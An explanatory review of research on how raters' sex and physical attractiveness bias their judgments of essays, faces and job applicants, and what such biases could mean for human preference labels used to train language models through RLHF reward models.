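# How raters' sex and attractiveness affect their judgments, and what this means for preference labels

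## How a rater's traits can enter a preference label

A preference label records which of two or more language model outputs a person judged better. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them use preference labels to steer them towards replies that people like. A rater is anyone who judges a person, a text or a model output, and the target is whatever they judge. A rater whose judgments are used to train or test a model is called a labeller. Raters differ in sex, looks and many other traits that have no bearing on whether a reply is good. The question is whether such traits, chiefly sex and physical attractiveness, nevertheless change raters' judgments, and whether those changes then affect the model.

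In most of the relevant experiments, people judged essays, job applicants or faces. No known study has recorded the attractiveness of the people who label model outputs. Any claim about looks and preference labels is therefore an inference from how people judge one another, and how well it holds depends on how the labels are produced.

### From a judgment to a reward model

The standard way of training on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same outputs, developers combine their rankings, for example by majority vote. Third, developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which scores how well any output meets the criterion. Fourth, they adjust the language model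 to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that, by convention, one annotator gives one binary judgment on each pair of outputs. There is often no other judgment to combine it with, so each rater's quirks enter the data unchanged. Any averaging happens later, when a single reward model is fitted to thousands of judgments.

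The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early interface from Anthropic, which makes Claude. A labeller talked with the model, received two candidate replies and chose between them on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The reward model's training used only which reply won. Professional workforces now produce the labels for the most popular models. Lambert lists as open questions who these people are and whether a lack of diversity among them has measurable effects on the model.

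The reward model's scores come from the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard tool for paired comparisons of any kind. If output A has score $r_A$ and output B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training fits the scores to raters' choices by lowering $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ for each labelled pair. This quantity is small when the chosen output scores much higher than the rejected one. If raters picked A over B in 73% of many comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be 1. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the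 gaps between scores.

The formula has no term for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with "no annotator effects", among the Bradley-Terry assumptions, and warns that the assumptions often fail in practice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave the name "hidden context" to information that affects the labels but is not among the reward model's inputs. Their examples include the annotator's identity.

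### Leniency, shared bias and interaction

Some of a rater's peculiarities reach the label and others do not. To tell them apart, write a rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating}=q+\ell+c\,x+b\,t\,x.$$

Here *q* is the target's quality, and ℓ is the rater's leniency, a tendency to score every target higher or lower than other raters do. The variable *x* is an irrelevant feature of the target, and *c* is shared bias, a pull towards that feature among all raters. The variable *t* is the rater's group, coded +1 for one group and −1 for the other (for example, women and men, or good-looking and plain raters). The coefficient *b* measures rater-by-target interaction, a bias whose size or direction depends on both the rater's trait and the target's. With *c* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, one group adds 0.7 points for each unit of *x* and the other subtracts 0.3.

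In this formula, a feature is "irrelevant" if it is not part of what the rater was asked to judge. A photograph clipped to an essay is irrelevant if the task is to grade the writing, but not if the task is to rate faces. Calling a feature irrelevant does not mean the raters are wrong, since it is disputed whether a difference between men's and women's judgments is an error or a legitimate difference of view.

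One candidate for *c* is the attractiveness halo, the tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated merits such as talent or intelligence. Here *x* is the attractiveness of the person rated, and *c* is positive if raters on average show the halo effect. If men show it more than women do, or plain raters more than attractive ones, then *b* is also nonzero. Most model outputs are text and don't show a person's looks, so for them *x* has to be another feature that varies between replies, such as length or tone.

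Now let one rater compare two outputs. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives

$$\text{rating}_A-\text{rating}_B=(q_A-q_B)+(c+b\,t)(x_A-x_B).$$

Leniency cancels out because it adds the same amount to both outputs' scores. If female labellers were on average a point more lenient than male ones, that alone would not change any pairwise label. Shared bias and interaction remain, each multiplied by the difference in *x*. So a rater's sex or looks can change a pairwise label only by interacting with something in which the two outputs differ.

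Real raters also differ in how widely they spread their scores. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments on tasks in mental healthcare, comes with a Bradley-Terry model that has an offset for each annotator, because some experts may hold stricter criteria than others, and a slope to account for the spread. A positive slope does not cancel in a comparison, but it does little harm because it makes a rater's choices more or less decisive without changing which output the rater tends to favour.

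Absolute scores lack this protection, and raters can differ widely in how high they score. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers scored, from 1 to 5, how well the emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' mean scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst models were 0.34 points apart. If different raters had scored different models, the differences between raters would have outweighed the differences between models.

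In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, all three raters scored every output, so each rater's leniency affected all eight models equally and could not change their order. But leaving out one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first on one reduced panel and last on another. The order changed because the raters disagreed about which models were better. This is an interaction between rater and target, but nobody has traced it to a particular trait. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the study's number of sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

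Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared scores with pairwise choices in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, each scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, judged the same paintings in pairs. Even with reference paintings to fix the levels of the scale, the specialists' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though some of the spread may come from the genres, since each panel saw only its own. The specialists agreed more in their pairwise choices than in their scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for scores.

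The cancellation of leniency can't explain that gain, because W compares the experts' rankings of the paintings, and an expert's leniency doesn't affect their ranking. Pairwise comparison must help in some other way, perhaps because a five-point scale forces experts to give the same score to paintings of unequal merit. Even with pairwise comparison, all five experts made the same choice on only 42.4% of pairs.

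Developers sometimes build pairs out of scores, for instance by matching the top-scored reply to a prompt with a lower-scored one. A rater's leniency still doesn't affect the label if the same rater scored both replies, but if two different raters scored them, the difference in their leniency can affect which reply is labeled as better.

### One bias, several panels

Suppose two replies are equally good but *x* is higher by 1 in the first, and treat the difference in their ratings as the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, raters in the +1 group prefer the first reply with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and raters in the −1 group with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. The share of labels favoring the first reply therefore depends on how many raters come from each group.

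| Panel | Interaction only (*b* = 0.5, *c* = 0) | Shared bias only (*b* = 0, *c* = 0.5) | Both (*b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the +1 group | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| All from the −1 group | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| Half and half | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% from the +1 group | 57% | 62% | 68% |

Each figure is the share of labels that favour the first reply. With a pure interaction, a balanced panel brings this share back to 50%, while an 80/20 panel leaves it at 57%. A shared bias gives 62% with every panel, so changing the panel's make-up doesn't help. It has to be corrected in the task, by hiding *x* from the raters or by matching the two outputs on it. When both biases are present, balancing the panel removes only the part due to the interaction.

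Collecting more labels from the same pool does not help either. With five raters drawn at random from the 80/20 pool and a majority vote on each pair, the first reply wins 64% of the time instead of 57%, so the vote enlarges the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a different cause, the strain raters may work under. If a fraction *f* of the labels shifts by an amount δ, the average shifts by *f*δ, however many labels there are. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also share quirks, in which case a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, are worth about 48 independent ones. The paper presents the effect as a hypothesis and the numbers as illustrations, but the algebra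 does not depend on why the labels shifted.

A reward model that fits the 80/20 panel exactly scores the first reply 0.30 points above the second, although the two are equally good. The final step of training can magnify this gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that when training penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, as it usually does, an error of Δ*r* in the score gap multiplies the odds of producing one reply over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a gap of 0.30, the factor is about 1.3 when λ is 1 and about 19 when λ is 0.1. These values assume an ideal optimum, and developers would have to measure how much of the effect appears in a real model.

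Researchers have measured such pulls for output length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters preferred the better of two outputs 66.9% of the time, and this figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any single rater was dropped. Some of the raters then judged 300 matched pairs in which the researchers had regenerated the weaker output to reverse which was longer. Under the assumptions of that analysis, about 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length. This looks like a large shared bias, though it may not have been equally strong in every rater.

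Sadab and Sakhawat estimated the pull for each rater separately. An extra emoji was associated with 0.085 more points from one rater, 0.329 more from another, and 0.024 fewer from the third, though the last estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. The average of the three, 0.13, corresponds to *c*, and each rater's departure from it is interaction. Because these are estimates for three individuals rather than two groups, they can't show whether sex or looks affect the pull. They do show that an average pull can combine one rater's strong habit with another's lack of it.

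Pairwise labels remove differences in raters' leniency, but they also lose most of the information about how strongly raters prefer one output to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when one Bradley-Terry model is fitted to labels from raters with different preferences, its scores rank outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. Suppose 80% of raters find one reply a point better and the other 20% find its rival ten points better. Average scores favour the rival by 1.2 points, while pairwise choices favour the first reply. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. Most labels go against replies about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot ends up giving less of this information, which benefits the majority little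 and greatly harms the students who need it.

A 50% split on a balanced panel is also ambiguous, because it could come from raters who were all indifferent between the two replies or from two groups with opposite leanings. A standard reward model gives the replies equal scores in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed a reward model that estimates a spread of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method identified the replies on which the two aims conflicted, even though the labels were not marked by task. A wide spread is a sign that something divides the raters, but finding out whether they divide by sex or attractiveness requires records of who they were, and such records are scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model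 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

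## Essays judged with the author's photograph attached

A small group of psychology experiments on essays did record who the raters were. Raters read a piece of writing with a photograph of its supposed author attached, then judged how good the work or the writer was. Because the raters judged text, these experiments are closer to labelling model outputs than most research on looks is. A halo effect would appear as a difference in average score between raters who saw an attractive author and raters who saw a plain one.

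### Male judges, then judges of both sexes

The best known of these experiments is Landy and Sigall's *Beauty Is Talent* (1974). Male college students rated either a good or a poor essay, which came with a photograph of its supposed author, an attractive or unattractive woman, or with no photograph. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that the students rated the essay substantially higher when the supposed author was attractive, and that the effect was especially strong when the essay was poor.

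There are at least two possible reasons why looks would matter more for a poor essay. A good essay may already score near the top of the scale, leaving little room for an attractive author to raise it. Or a poor essay may be harder to place, because a well-disposed reader excuses faults that another reader doesn't. Either way, the photograph's effect depended on the quality of the essay, whereas the coefficients *c* and *b* in the earlier formula add a fixed number of points. If a rater had to choose between a good essay by a plain author and a poor one by an attractive author, a halo like this would narrow the gap between them, and could reverse the choice if the gap was small.

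Because all the judges were men, the experiment could not show whether the rater's sex mattered. With men coded +1, it measured only the sum *c* + *b*. The men's ratings would be the same whether women share the halo (*b* = 0), show none (*b* = *c*) or mark the attractive author down (*b* larger than *c*). The photographed authors were all women, so the experiment also could not show whether good looks would have helped a male author.

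An older experiment had the opposite gap, because no men took part. According to Hill's *Cultural stereotypes and discrimination in impression formation* (1974), Goldberg gave women stories that were identical except for the author's name, and the women rated the stories higher when the name was a man's. The result could not show whether men would have done the same.

In the first of two experiments in Kaplan (1978), men and women judged an essay supposedly written by an attractive or an unattractive woman. The men rated the attractive author as significantly more talented. The women rated her as less talented, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, men and women judged essays with male authors, and the results suggested that they did not favor attractive men. The talent ratings are only indirect evidence about preference labels, which rate the text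 rather than the writer.

The first experiment is weak evidence that women penalise attractive women, because the difference in women's ratings was not significant. A gap of this size would turn up fairly often by chance even if women had no bias, and such data usually leave room for a modest bias in the other direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the men's halo is +0.6 standard deviations and the women's is −0.2, each with a standard error of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval for the women runs from −0.69 to +0.29, so they might well be mildly biased in the attractive author's favour. The gap between the sexes is 0.8, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.49. These data would be fair evidence that men show more of a halo than women do, but poor evidence that women reverse it.

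A significant result for men and a non-significant one for women do not prove that the sexes differ. If the women's halo in the example were zero, the gap between the sexes would be 0.6, with an interval from −0.09 to 1.29, which includes zero. Researchers have to test this gap directly to find out whether the rater's sex matters.

Kaplan's second experiment makes it less likely that the men favoured the attractive woman only because people favour good-looking members of the opposite sex. If that were the reason, women should have favoured the attractive man, and the results gave no sign of that. A general same-sex penalty, which some hiring experiments report, doesn't fit well either, because it should have lowered men's ratings of attractive men.

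The contrast between male and female authors is uncertain because it comes from comparing two experiments that used different photographs, and the choice of photographs can matter. Hill's experiment used four pictures, one of an attractive and one of an unattractive person of each sex. Students rated the unattractive woman as significantly less attractive than the unattractive man, so the two women differed more in looks than the two men did. With pictures like these, a larger halo effect for women could come partly from the wider gap in looks. With only one picture per category, any other difference between the two women, such as their expressions or clothes, would also count as an effect of attractiveness.

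Hill had 40 men and 40 women predict how well the person in the photograph would do at finding hidden figures in a pattern. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average prediction was 0.85 for attractive people and 0.40 for unattractive ones. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much looks affected their predictions, whichever sex they were judging. But each combination of rater's sex, target's sex and target's looks had only about ten raters, so Hill would probably have missed any difference that wasn't large.

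Hill described one version of the task as masculine and the other as feminine, though pilot raters had judged them equally difficult. Comparing the two versions, students expected the attractive woman to do relatively better on the feminine one than the unattractive woman. The corresponding shift towards the masculine version for men was not statistically significant. The effect of good looks on judgments of ability may therefore depend on the task, and a halo found with one essay topic need not occur with another.

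### The halo across many experiments

Single experiments of this size can't settle whether the rater's sex matters. *Good-Looking People Are Not What We Think* (Feingold, 1992) combined 78 experiments from 30 American and Canadian studies, with a total of 4,727 raters. In each experiment, one group of raters judged an attractive person and another judged an unattractive one, usually from a photograph. Feingold measured the halo as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive *d* means that raters rated the attractive person higher on the trait.

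| Trait | Men rating men | Women rating men | Men rating women | Women rating women | All experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social skills | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Dominance | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Sociability | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Intelligence | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Character | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

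The last column also includes experiments that didn't separate male from female raters. The halo effect is fairly small for intelligence, the trait closest to writing ability. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen rating of an attractive person is higher than a randomly chosen rating of an unattractive one 59% of the time. For social skills, the figure is 73%. Raters didn't judge attractive people to be more honest or kind, traits Feingold counted under character, and they judged them to be less modest (*d* = −0.34).

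A separate review by Eagly and colleagues (1991) found much the same order. The halo was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence and near zero for integrity and concern for others. It was moderate on average but varied considerably between studies. If this pattern holds for text, an author's photograph should affect judgments of how friendly a reply sounds more than judgments of whether it is honest, but neither review tested that.

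In Feingold's analysis, the rater's sex made no significant difference for any trait, either alone or in combination with the target's sex. The target's sex mattered only for sexual warmth, where the halo was 0.96 for women and 0.42 for men. Women rated attractive women as more intelligent by almost as much as men did, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.57 for women rating women. This is evidence against a general reversal of the kind suggested by Kaplan's results for female judges.

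The same figures are consistent with a smaller effect. Men rated attractive men as barely more intelligent than less attractive men. Across the table's entries for intelligence, the halo averaged about 0.34 when rater and target were of opposite sexes and 0.17 when they were of the same sex. Feingold's confidence intervals imply that the difference between these averages is between about −0.09 and 0.42, so there may be no interaction, or one as large as the halo itself.

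Feingold's method may also have hidden some differences between male and female raters. Many studies that found no significant effect of the rater's sex reported only the overall effect of looks, and for these he assumed that the halo was the same for male and female raters. This pulls the averages for men and women closer together. However, the analysis was less exposed than most to journals' preference for striking results, because only 31% of its effect sizes came from figures reported in journal articles. Most of the rest came from dissertations, convention papers and unpublished data. Feingold sorted the experiments by the sex of raters and targets but not by the raters' own looks, so his averages can't show whether attractive raters judge differently from unattractive ones.

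These results don't overturn Kaplan's, because Feingold left out experiments in which raters evaluated job applicants or people performing a task. He wanted studies of general impressions, and in most of those the raters had little information besides a photograph. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish two kinds of halo that help to explain why this matters. In the weaker kind, raters who know little about a person like the person's face and assume the person is clever. In the stronger kind, the halo changes their judgment of something they could assess for themselves. Landy and Sigall's students had the whole essay in front of them, just as a labeller may have a complete reply, which is why Nisbett and Wilson took their result as support for the stronger kind.

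Knowing more about a person doesn't necessarily remove the halo effect. Eagly and colleagues found that its strength varied with whether raters had individual details about the person. In a later set of 11 meta-analyses, *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?*, Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000) found that people judged attractive adults more favourably even when they knew them.

A halo would be less of a problem if attractive people really were more able. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, notes that removing a halo can make judgments less accurate when the overall impression is a valid guide to the trait. The evidence suggests that attractiveness is not a valid guide to academic ability. Feingold also reviewed studies that measured people's actual traits and found that attractiveness was generally only trivially related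 to mental ability, though attractive people were more socially skilled. In *Blinded by Beauty*, Talamas, Mavor and Perrett (2016) examined judgments of the faces of 100 university students. Attractiveness ratings correlated highly with the academic performance that raters expected, but not with the students' actual performance.

### Whether raters notice the halo

Instructing raters to ignore a photograph might be enough if they could tell when it was swaying them. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people notice a halo effect in their own judgments, though they studied how liking a person affects judgments of his looks, not the reverse.

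In one study, 118 University of Michigan students, 62 men and 56 women, watched a videotaped interview of about seven minutes with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, encouraged discussion and respected his students. The other half saw a version in which he was cold, allowed little discussion and gave weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students said how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating.

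On an eight-point scale, average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, while the great majority of the second found it irritating. The reported test statistics correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.9 for appearance and 0.7 for mannerisms and accent, well above Feingold's 0.31 for intelligence. The results were very similar for male and female students.

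Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students to check whether the instructor had actually looked better in the warm version, perhaps because he smiled more. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions, so what he said had changed how the first group thought he looked.

The researchers then asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the instructor had influenced their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not, and those who thought it had were as likely to say it lowered their ratings as raised them. Another 56 students were asked whether these features had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which reversed cause and effect. When pressed in interviews, most still denied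 that their liking had influenced their ratings. One woman said of his appearance, "I made my judgment about his appearance and then I stuck with it."

Only 34 students answered the first question, split between two versions, so the even balance between "raised" and "lowered" is a rough finding. The denials are harder to dismiss, because students repeated them even when the researchers pressed them. Nisbett and Wilson also supposed that Landy and Sigall's students would have been horrified to learn that an author's looks had affected the marks they gave, but they had not questioned those students.

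The experiment tested whether raters knew what had influenced them and did not ask them to correct their ratings. Still, raters who deny that a feature influenced them have no reason to adjust for it, and those who mistake the direction of the influence may adjust the wrong judgment. A student who thought they disliked the instructor because of his accent would, if asked to be fair, raise the liking score and leave the accent score alone. The same problem could affect labellers told to disregard an author's photograph. Researchers can detect the bias by showing the same text with different photographs to different groups, but each labeller sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

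Nisbett and Wilson recommended that people who set rules for blind review distrust even honest reviewers' assurances that they judge independently. Hiding a photograph leaves the essay unchanged, but developers can't hide features of the writing, such as polish, without changing the output the labeller is supposed to judge.

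## Résumé studies that varied the rater as well as the applicant

The essay experiments recorded the raters' sex at most, so they can't show whether good-looking raters judge differently from plain ones. A few studies of hiring and admissions also measured the raters' looks. A résumé, like an essay, gives the rater something substantial to read alongside the photograph. But the rater of a résumé is choosing a person, possibly a future colleague, and that may change how looks matter.

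### Raters sorted by sex and looks

Dipboye, Arvey and Terpstra (1977), in *Sex and physical attractiveness of raters and applicants as determinants of resumé evaluations*, sorted 110 students into six groups by sex and by high, moderate or low attractiveness. Playing interviewers, each student evaluated 12 invented applicants, one for every combination of two sexes, three levels of attractiveness and two levels of qualifications. This let the researchers compare the scores that the same student gave to attractive and unattractive applicants, so differences in leniency between students didn't affect the comparison.

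Students preferred well-qualified applicants to poorly qualified ones, men to women, and attractive applicants to unattractive ones, regardless of the interviewer's sex and looks. The researchers attributed the last two preferences to stereotypes about sex and beauty. In the earlier formula's terms, they found a shared bias *c* and no sign that the interviewer's traits changed its direction.

The study is much better at detecting a bias that raters share than a difference in bias between groups of raters. A student's halo is the average score they gave attractive applicants minus the average they gave unattractive ones. All 110 students contribute to the estimate of the average halo, but a comparison between two of the six groups uses only about 18 students from each. If two groups differed by half a standard deviation of these halos, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference in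 only about three experiments out of ten. If all the men and all the women, about 55 of each, differed by the same amount, the test would detect it in about three out of four. If they differed by 0.3 standard deviations, the test would miss it two times out of three.

Smaller studies are even harder to interpret. In *Physical attractiveness, age, and sex as determinants of reactions to resumes*, 60 MBA students rated applicants for tax manager, postmaster or high school vice principal, with only 20 students, half of them women, assigned to each job. Looks raised the ratings for all three jobs, and the rater's sex had no significant overall effect. This means that neither sex was significantly more lenient overall, but men and women could still have differed in how much an applicant's looks affected their ratings. Some interactions between traits were significant. However, five traits have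 26 possible interactions per job, and testing all of them for three jobs would produce about four significant results by chance.

Bugg (1987), in *The Effects of Applicant Sex, Applicant Attractiveness, Rater Sex and Sex-Role Stereotype*, asked undergraduates in the allied health sciences to rate four applicants for admission, one attractive and one unattractive applicant of each sex. Women were more lenient, giving higher suitability ratings than men did. There was also a significant interaction between rater sex and applicant attractiveness, meaning that an applicant's looks affected men's and women's ratings differently.

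### The same-sex penalty

Unlike these studies, Agthe, Spörrle and Maner (2011), in *Does Being Attractive Always Help?*, reported that raters marked attractive people down. In three experiments at a German university, they looked for a same-sex penalty, meaning a lower rating for an attractive target than for a plain one when both are the same sex as the rater.

In Study 1, 223 female and 162 male students each read one application for a job as an editor in the political and economic section of a well-known magazine. The cover letter and résumé described a fairly well-qualified candidate, and only the candidate's sex and passport-sized photograph varied. The students rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to recommend hiring the candidate. Because each student saw only one candidate, none could tell that the researchers were varying looks.

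Study 2 replaced the photographs with five-minute videos of admission interviews. The actors playing the applicants used identical scripts, and 265 psychology students rated how likely they would be to recommend admission. In Study 3, 127 students read about a successful creative director at an advertising company and rated how much the director's success was due to ability, intelligence, talent and skills. The table gives the average score for the plain target, then for the attractive one, with the change in brackets.

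| Raters and targets | Study 1: hiring (1–10) | Study 2: admission (1–10) | Study 3: ability (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men judging women | 5.41 → 6.77 (+1.36) | 4.54 → 7.77 (+3.23) | 3.52 → 4.26 (+0.74) |
| Women judging men | 5.59 → 7.24 (+1.65) | 5.94 → 7.73 (+1.79) | 3.78 → 3.98 (+0.20) |
| Men judging men | 6.19 → 5.35 (−0.84) | 6.96 → 6.12 (−0.84) | 3.69 → 3.64 (−0.05) |
| Women judging women | 6.56 → 5.92 (−0.64) | 7.22 → 6.52 (−0.70) | 4.12 → 3.82 (−0.30) |

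In all three studies, good looks raised a target's score when the rater was of the opposite sex and lowered it when the rater was of the same sex. In Study 1, the three-way interaction between rater's sex, applicant's sex and applicant's looks had F(1, 376) = 25.70 and accounted for about 6% of the variation in hiring scores. F compares the variation that an effect accounts for with the variation among raters in the same condition, and would be around 1 if there were no effect.

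The penalty itself is less certain than the interaction. Agthe and colleagues tested it on male and female raters together and found it significant in Studies 1 and 2. If the students in Study 1 were spread evenly over the conditions, the 95% interval runs from about −1.34 to +0.06 for women judging women and from about −1.84 to +0.16 for men judging men, so neither sex's penalty would be significant on its own. In Study 3 the penalty wasn't significant even for both sexes together, and the three-way interaction was much weaker (F(1, 119) = 4.75). The paper calls the men's part of it marginally significant (p = .06). This looks like a one-tailed test, since the usual two-tailed test would give about .11.

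When the researchers combined the three studies, people's looks correlated at 0.41 with the ratings they received from raters of the opposite sex and at −0.16 with those from raters of the same sex. Both correlations were statistically significant.

Study 1, like Hill's experiment, used only one photograph for each combination of sex and looks. Suppose the attractive woman also looked less serious than the plain one, and this lowered her ratings by 0.64 points among men and women alike. Then her attractiveness would have had no effect on women's ratings and would have raised men's by 2.00 points instead of 1.36. The gap between men and women would still be 2.00 points, because both sexes judged the same two faces. Using one photograph per condition is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that raters penalise attractive people of their own sex than for the claim that men and women respond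 differently to the same face. An odd photograph could create the difference between the sexes only if its oddity affected men's and women's ratings differently.

An earlier paper, Agthe, Spörrle and Försterling's *Success Attributions and More* (2008), used more faces. In it, 419 students read about a person who had won an early promotion and saw one of 12 photographs, three for each combination of sex and looks. They rated the importance of ability and luck from 1 to 10, and the researchers subtracted the luck rating from the ability rating. When women rated women, the average score fell from 3.13 for plain faces to 0.14 for attractive ones. When men rated men, it fell from 2.02 to −0.30, meaning they gave luck slightly more credit than ability when the man was attractive. Each drop was significant on its own. With three faces per condition, a single odd face is unlikely to explain the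 results, but three is still not many, and attributing someone's promotion to luck is milder than rejecting them.

If the pattern is real, the make-up of a panel can decide whether looks help or hurt. In Study 1, good looks raised a woman's hiring score by 1.36 points among men and lowered it by 0.64 among women. With 80% men on the panel, the average effect is

$$0.8\times 1.36+0.2\times(-0.64)=+0.96,$$

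and with 20% men it is −0.24. The same calculation for male applicants gives the opposite pattern.

| Panel | Effect of looks on a woman's score | Effect of looks on a man's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% men | +0.96 | −0.34 |
| Half men, half women | +0.36 | +0.41 |
| 20% men | −0.24 | +1.15 |

In the earlier formula, with male raters coded +1, the figures give *c* = 0.36 and *b* = 1.00 for female applicants, and *c* = 0.41 and *b* = −1.25 for male applicants. The interaction is roughly three times as large as the shared bias. Agthe and colleagues recommended that employers use assessors of both sexes, but an equal split would still leave attractive applicants of either sex with an advantage of about 0.4 points. They also recommended leaving out the photograph, which would remove the remaining advantage.

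The table's negative figure, −0.24, is uncertain. Assuming again that the conditions were evenly filled, its interval runs from −0.84 to +0.36, so good looks might still slightly help a woman judged by a mostly female panel. The interval for the 1.20-point difference between the two lopsided panels excludes zero, running from 0.39 to 2.01.

Averaging across male and female applicants can hide a penalty for attractive applicants of the rater's own sex. If half the applicants were women and half were men, the men in Study 1 would give attractive applicants 0.26 points more on average, and the women about 0.5 more. Both sexes would appear simply to favour attractive people, as all the groups did in the experiment by Dipboye and colleagues. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because raters can favour attractive applicants overall and still penalise those of their own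 sex. Detecting that penalty requires testing the three-way interaction.

Feingold's review found no such penalty even though he separated the four combinations of rater's and target's sex, so averaging can't explain the difference. Agthe and colleagues suggest that many earlier studies used faces too ordinary to threaten anyone. That doesn't fit their own Study 2 well, because men scored the "attractive" man 0.84 points below the plain one, although students who rated the actors beforehand had given him an average of only 5.56 out of 10. The task seems a likelier reason. Feingold left out evaluations of job applicants, and deciding whether to let someone into one's own workplace or university may provoke feelings that guessing a stranger's intelligence does not.

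### The rater's own looks and self-esteem

If raters penalise attractive applicants because they feel outshone, raters who are good-looking themselves should do so less. *Don't hate me because I'm beautiful* (Agthe, Spörrle and Maner, 2010) tested this in the second of its two experiments. In the first, 2,639 students compared applicants with one another, which is closer to preference labelling than scoring them one at a time.

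Pacific Standard's *Qualified, But Just Too Handsome* reports that students in the first experiment ranked three finalists for a scholarship after seeing their grades, extracurricular activities and photographs. Random choice would put each finalist first a third of the time. Men judging women put the most attractive finalist first 49.9% of the time and the least attractive 16.5%. Women judging men put the most attractive finalist first 42.5% of the time. When students ranked people of their own sex, the preference for attractive finalists disappeared.

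The Bradley-Terry formula can translate the men's choices into reward-model scores. Extended to three options, it makes each option's chance of coming first proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the option's score. If the finalists were otherwise equal, shares of 49.9% and 16.5% imply a score gap of ln(49.9/16.5), or about 1.1, so a man choosing between only those two women would pick the more attractive one 75% of the time. Students did not favour attractive finalists of their own sex, which is a weaker result than a penalty for attractiveness.

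In the second experiment, 622 students imagined they were recruiters and evaluated a candidate whose photograph was either highly or moderately attractive. An independent panel rated the students' looks. Moderately attractive women judged female candidates more harshly when the candidates were highly attractive, and moderately attractive men did the same with male candidates. Highly attractive students showed no such bias. The paper's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Do we have a bias for or against attractive people?* (2011), attributes this to the "especially potent social threats" that very attractive people pose to average-looking members of their own sex.

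So the effect of a rater's looks may depend on the rater's sex and on the target's looks and sex. Ordinary-looking people make up most of almost any panel, so the penalty wouldn't become much smaller unless the panel included a good many highly attractive raters.

The raters' looks had a different effect in *You're better than I if you're hotter than I* (Montoya, 2014). Montoya asked 113 students to rate photographs of people of the opposite sex, then photographed the students and had five people rate their looks from 1 to 10. Each extra point of a student's own looks went with ratings of all the people in the photographs that were 0.11 points lower for sociability and 0.15 lower for being well adjusted. The students' looks were not significantly related to their ratings of how dominant and strong people seemed.

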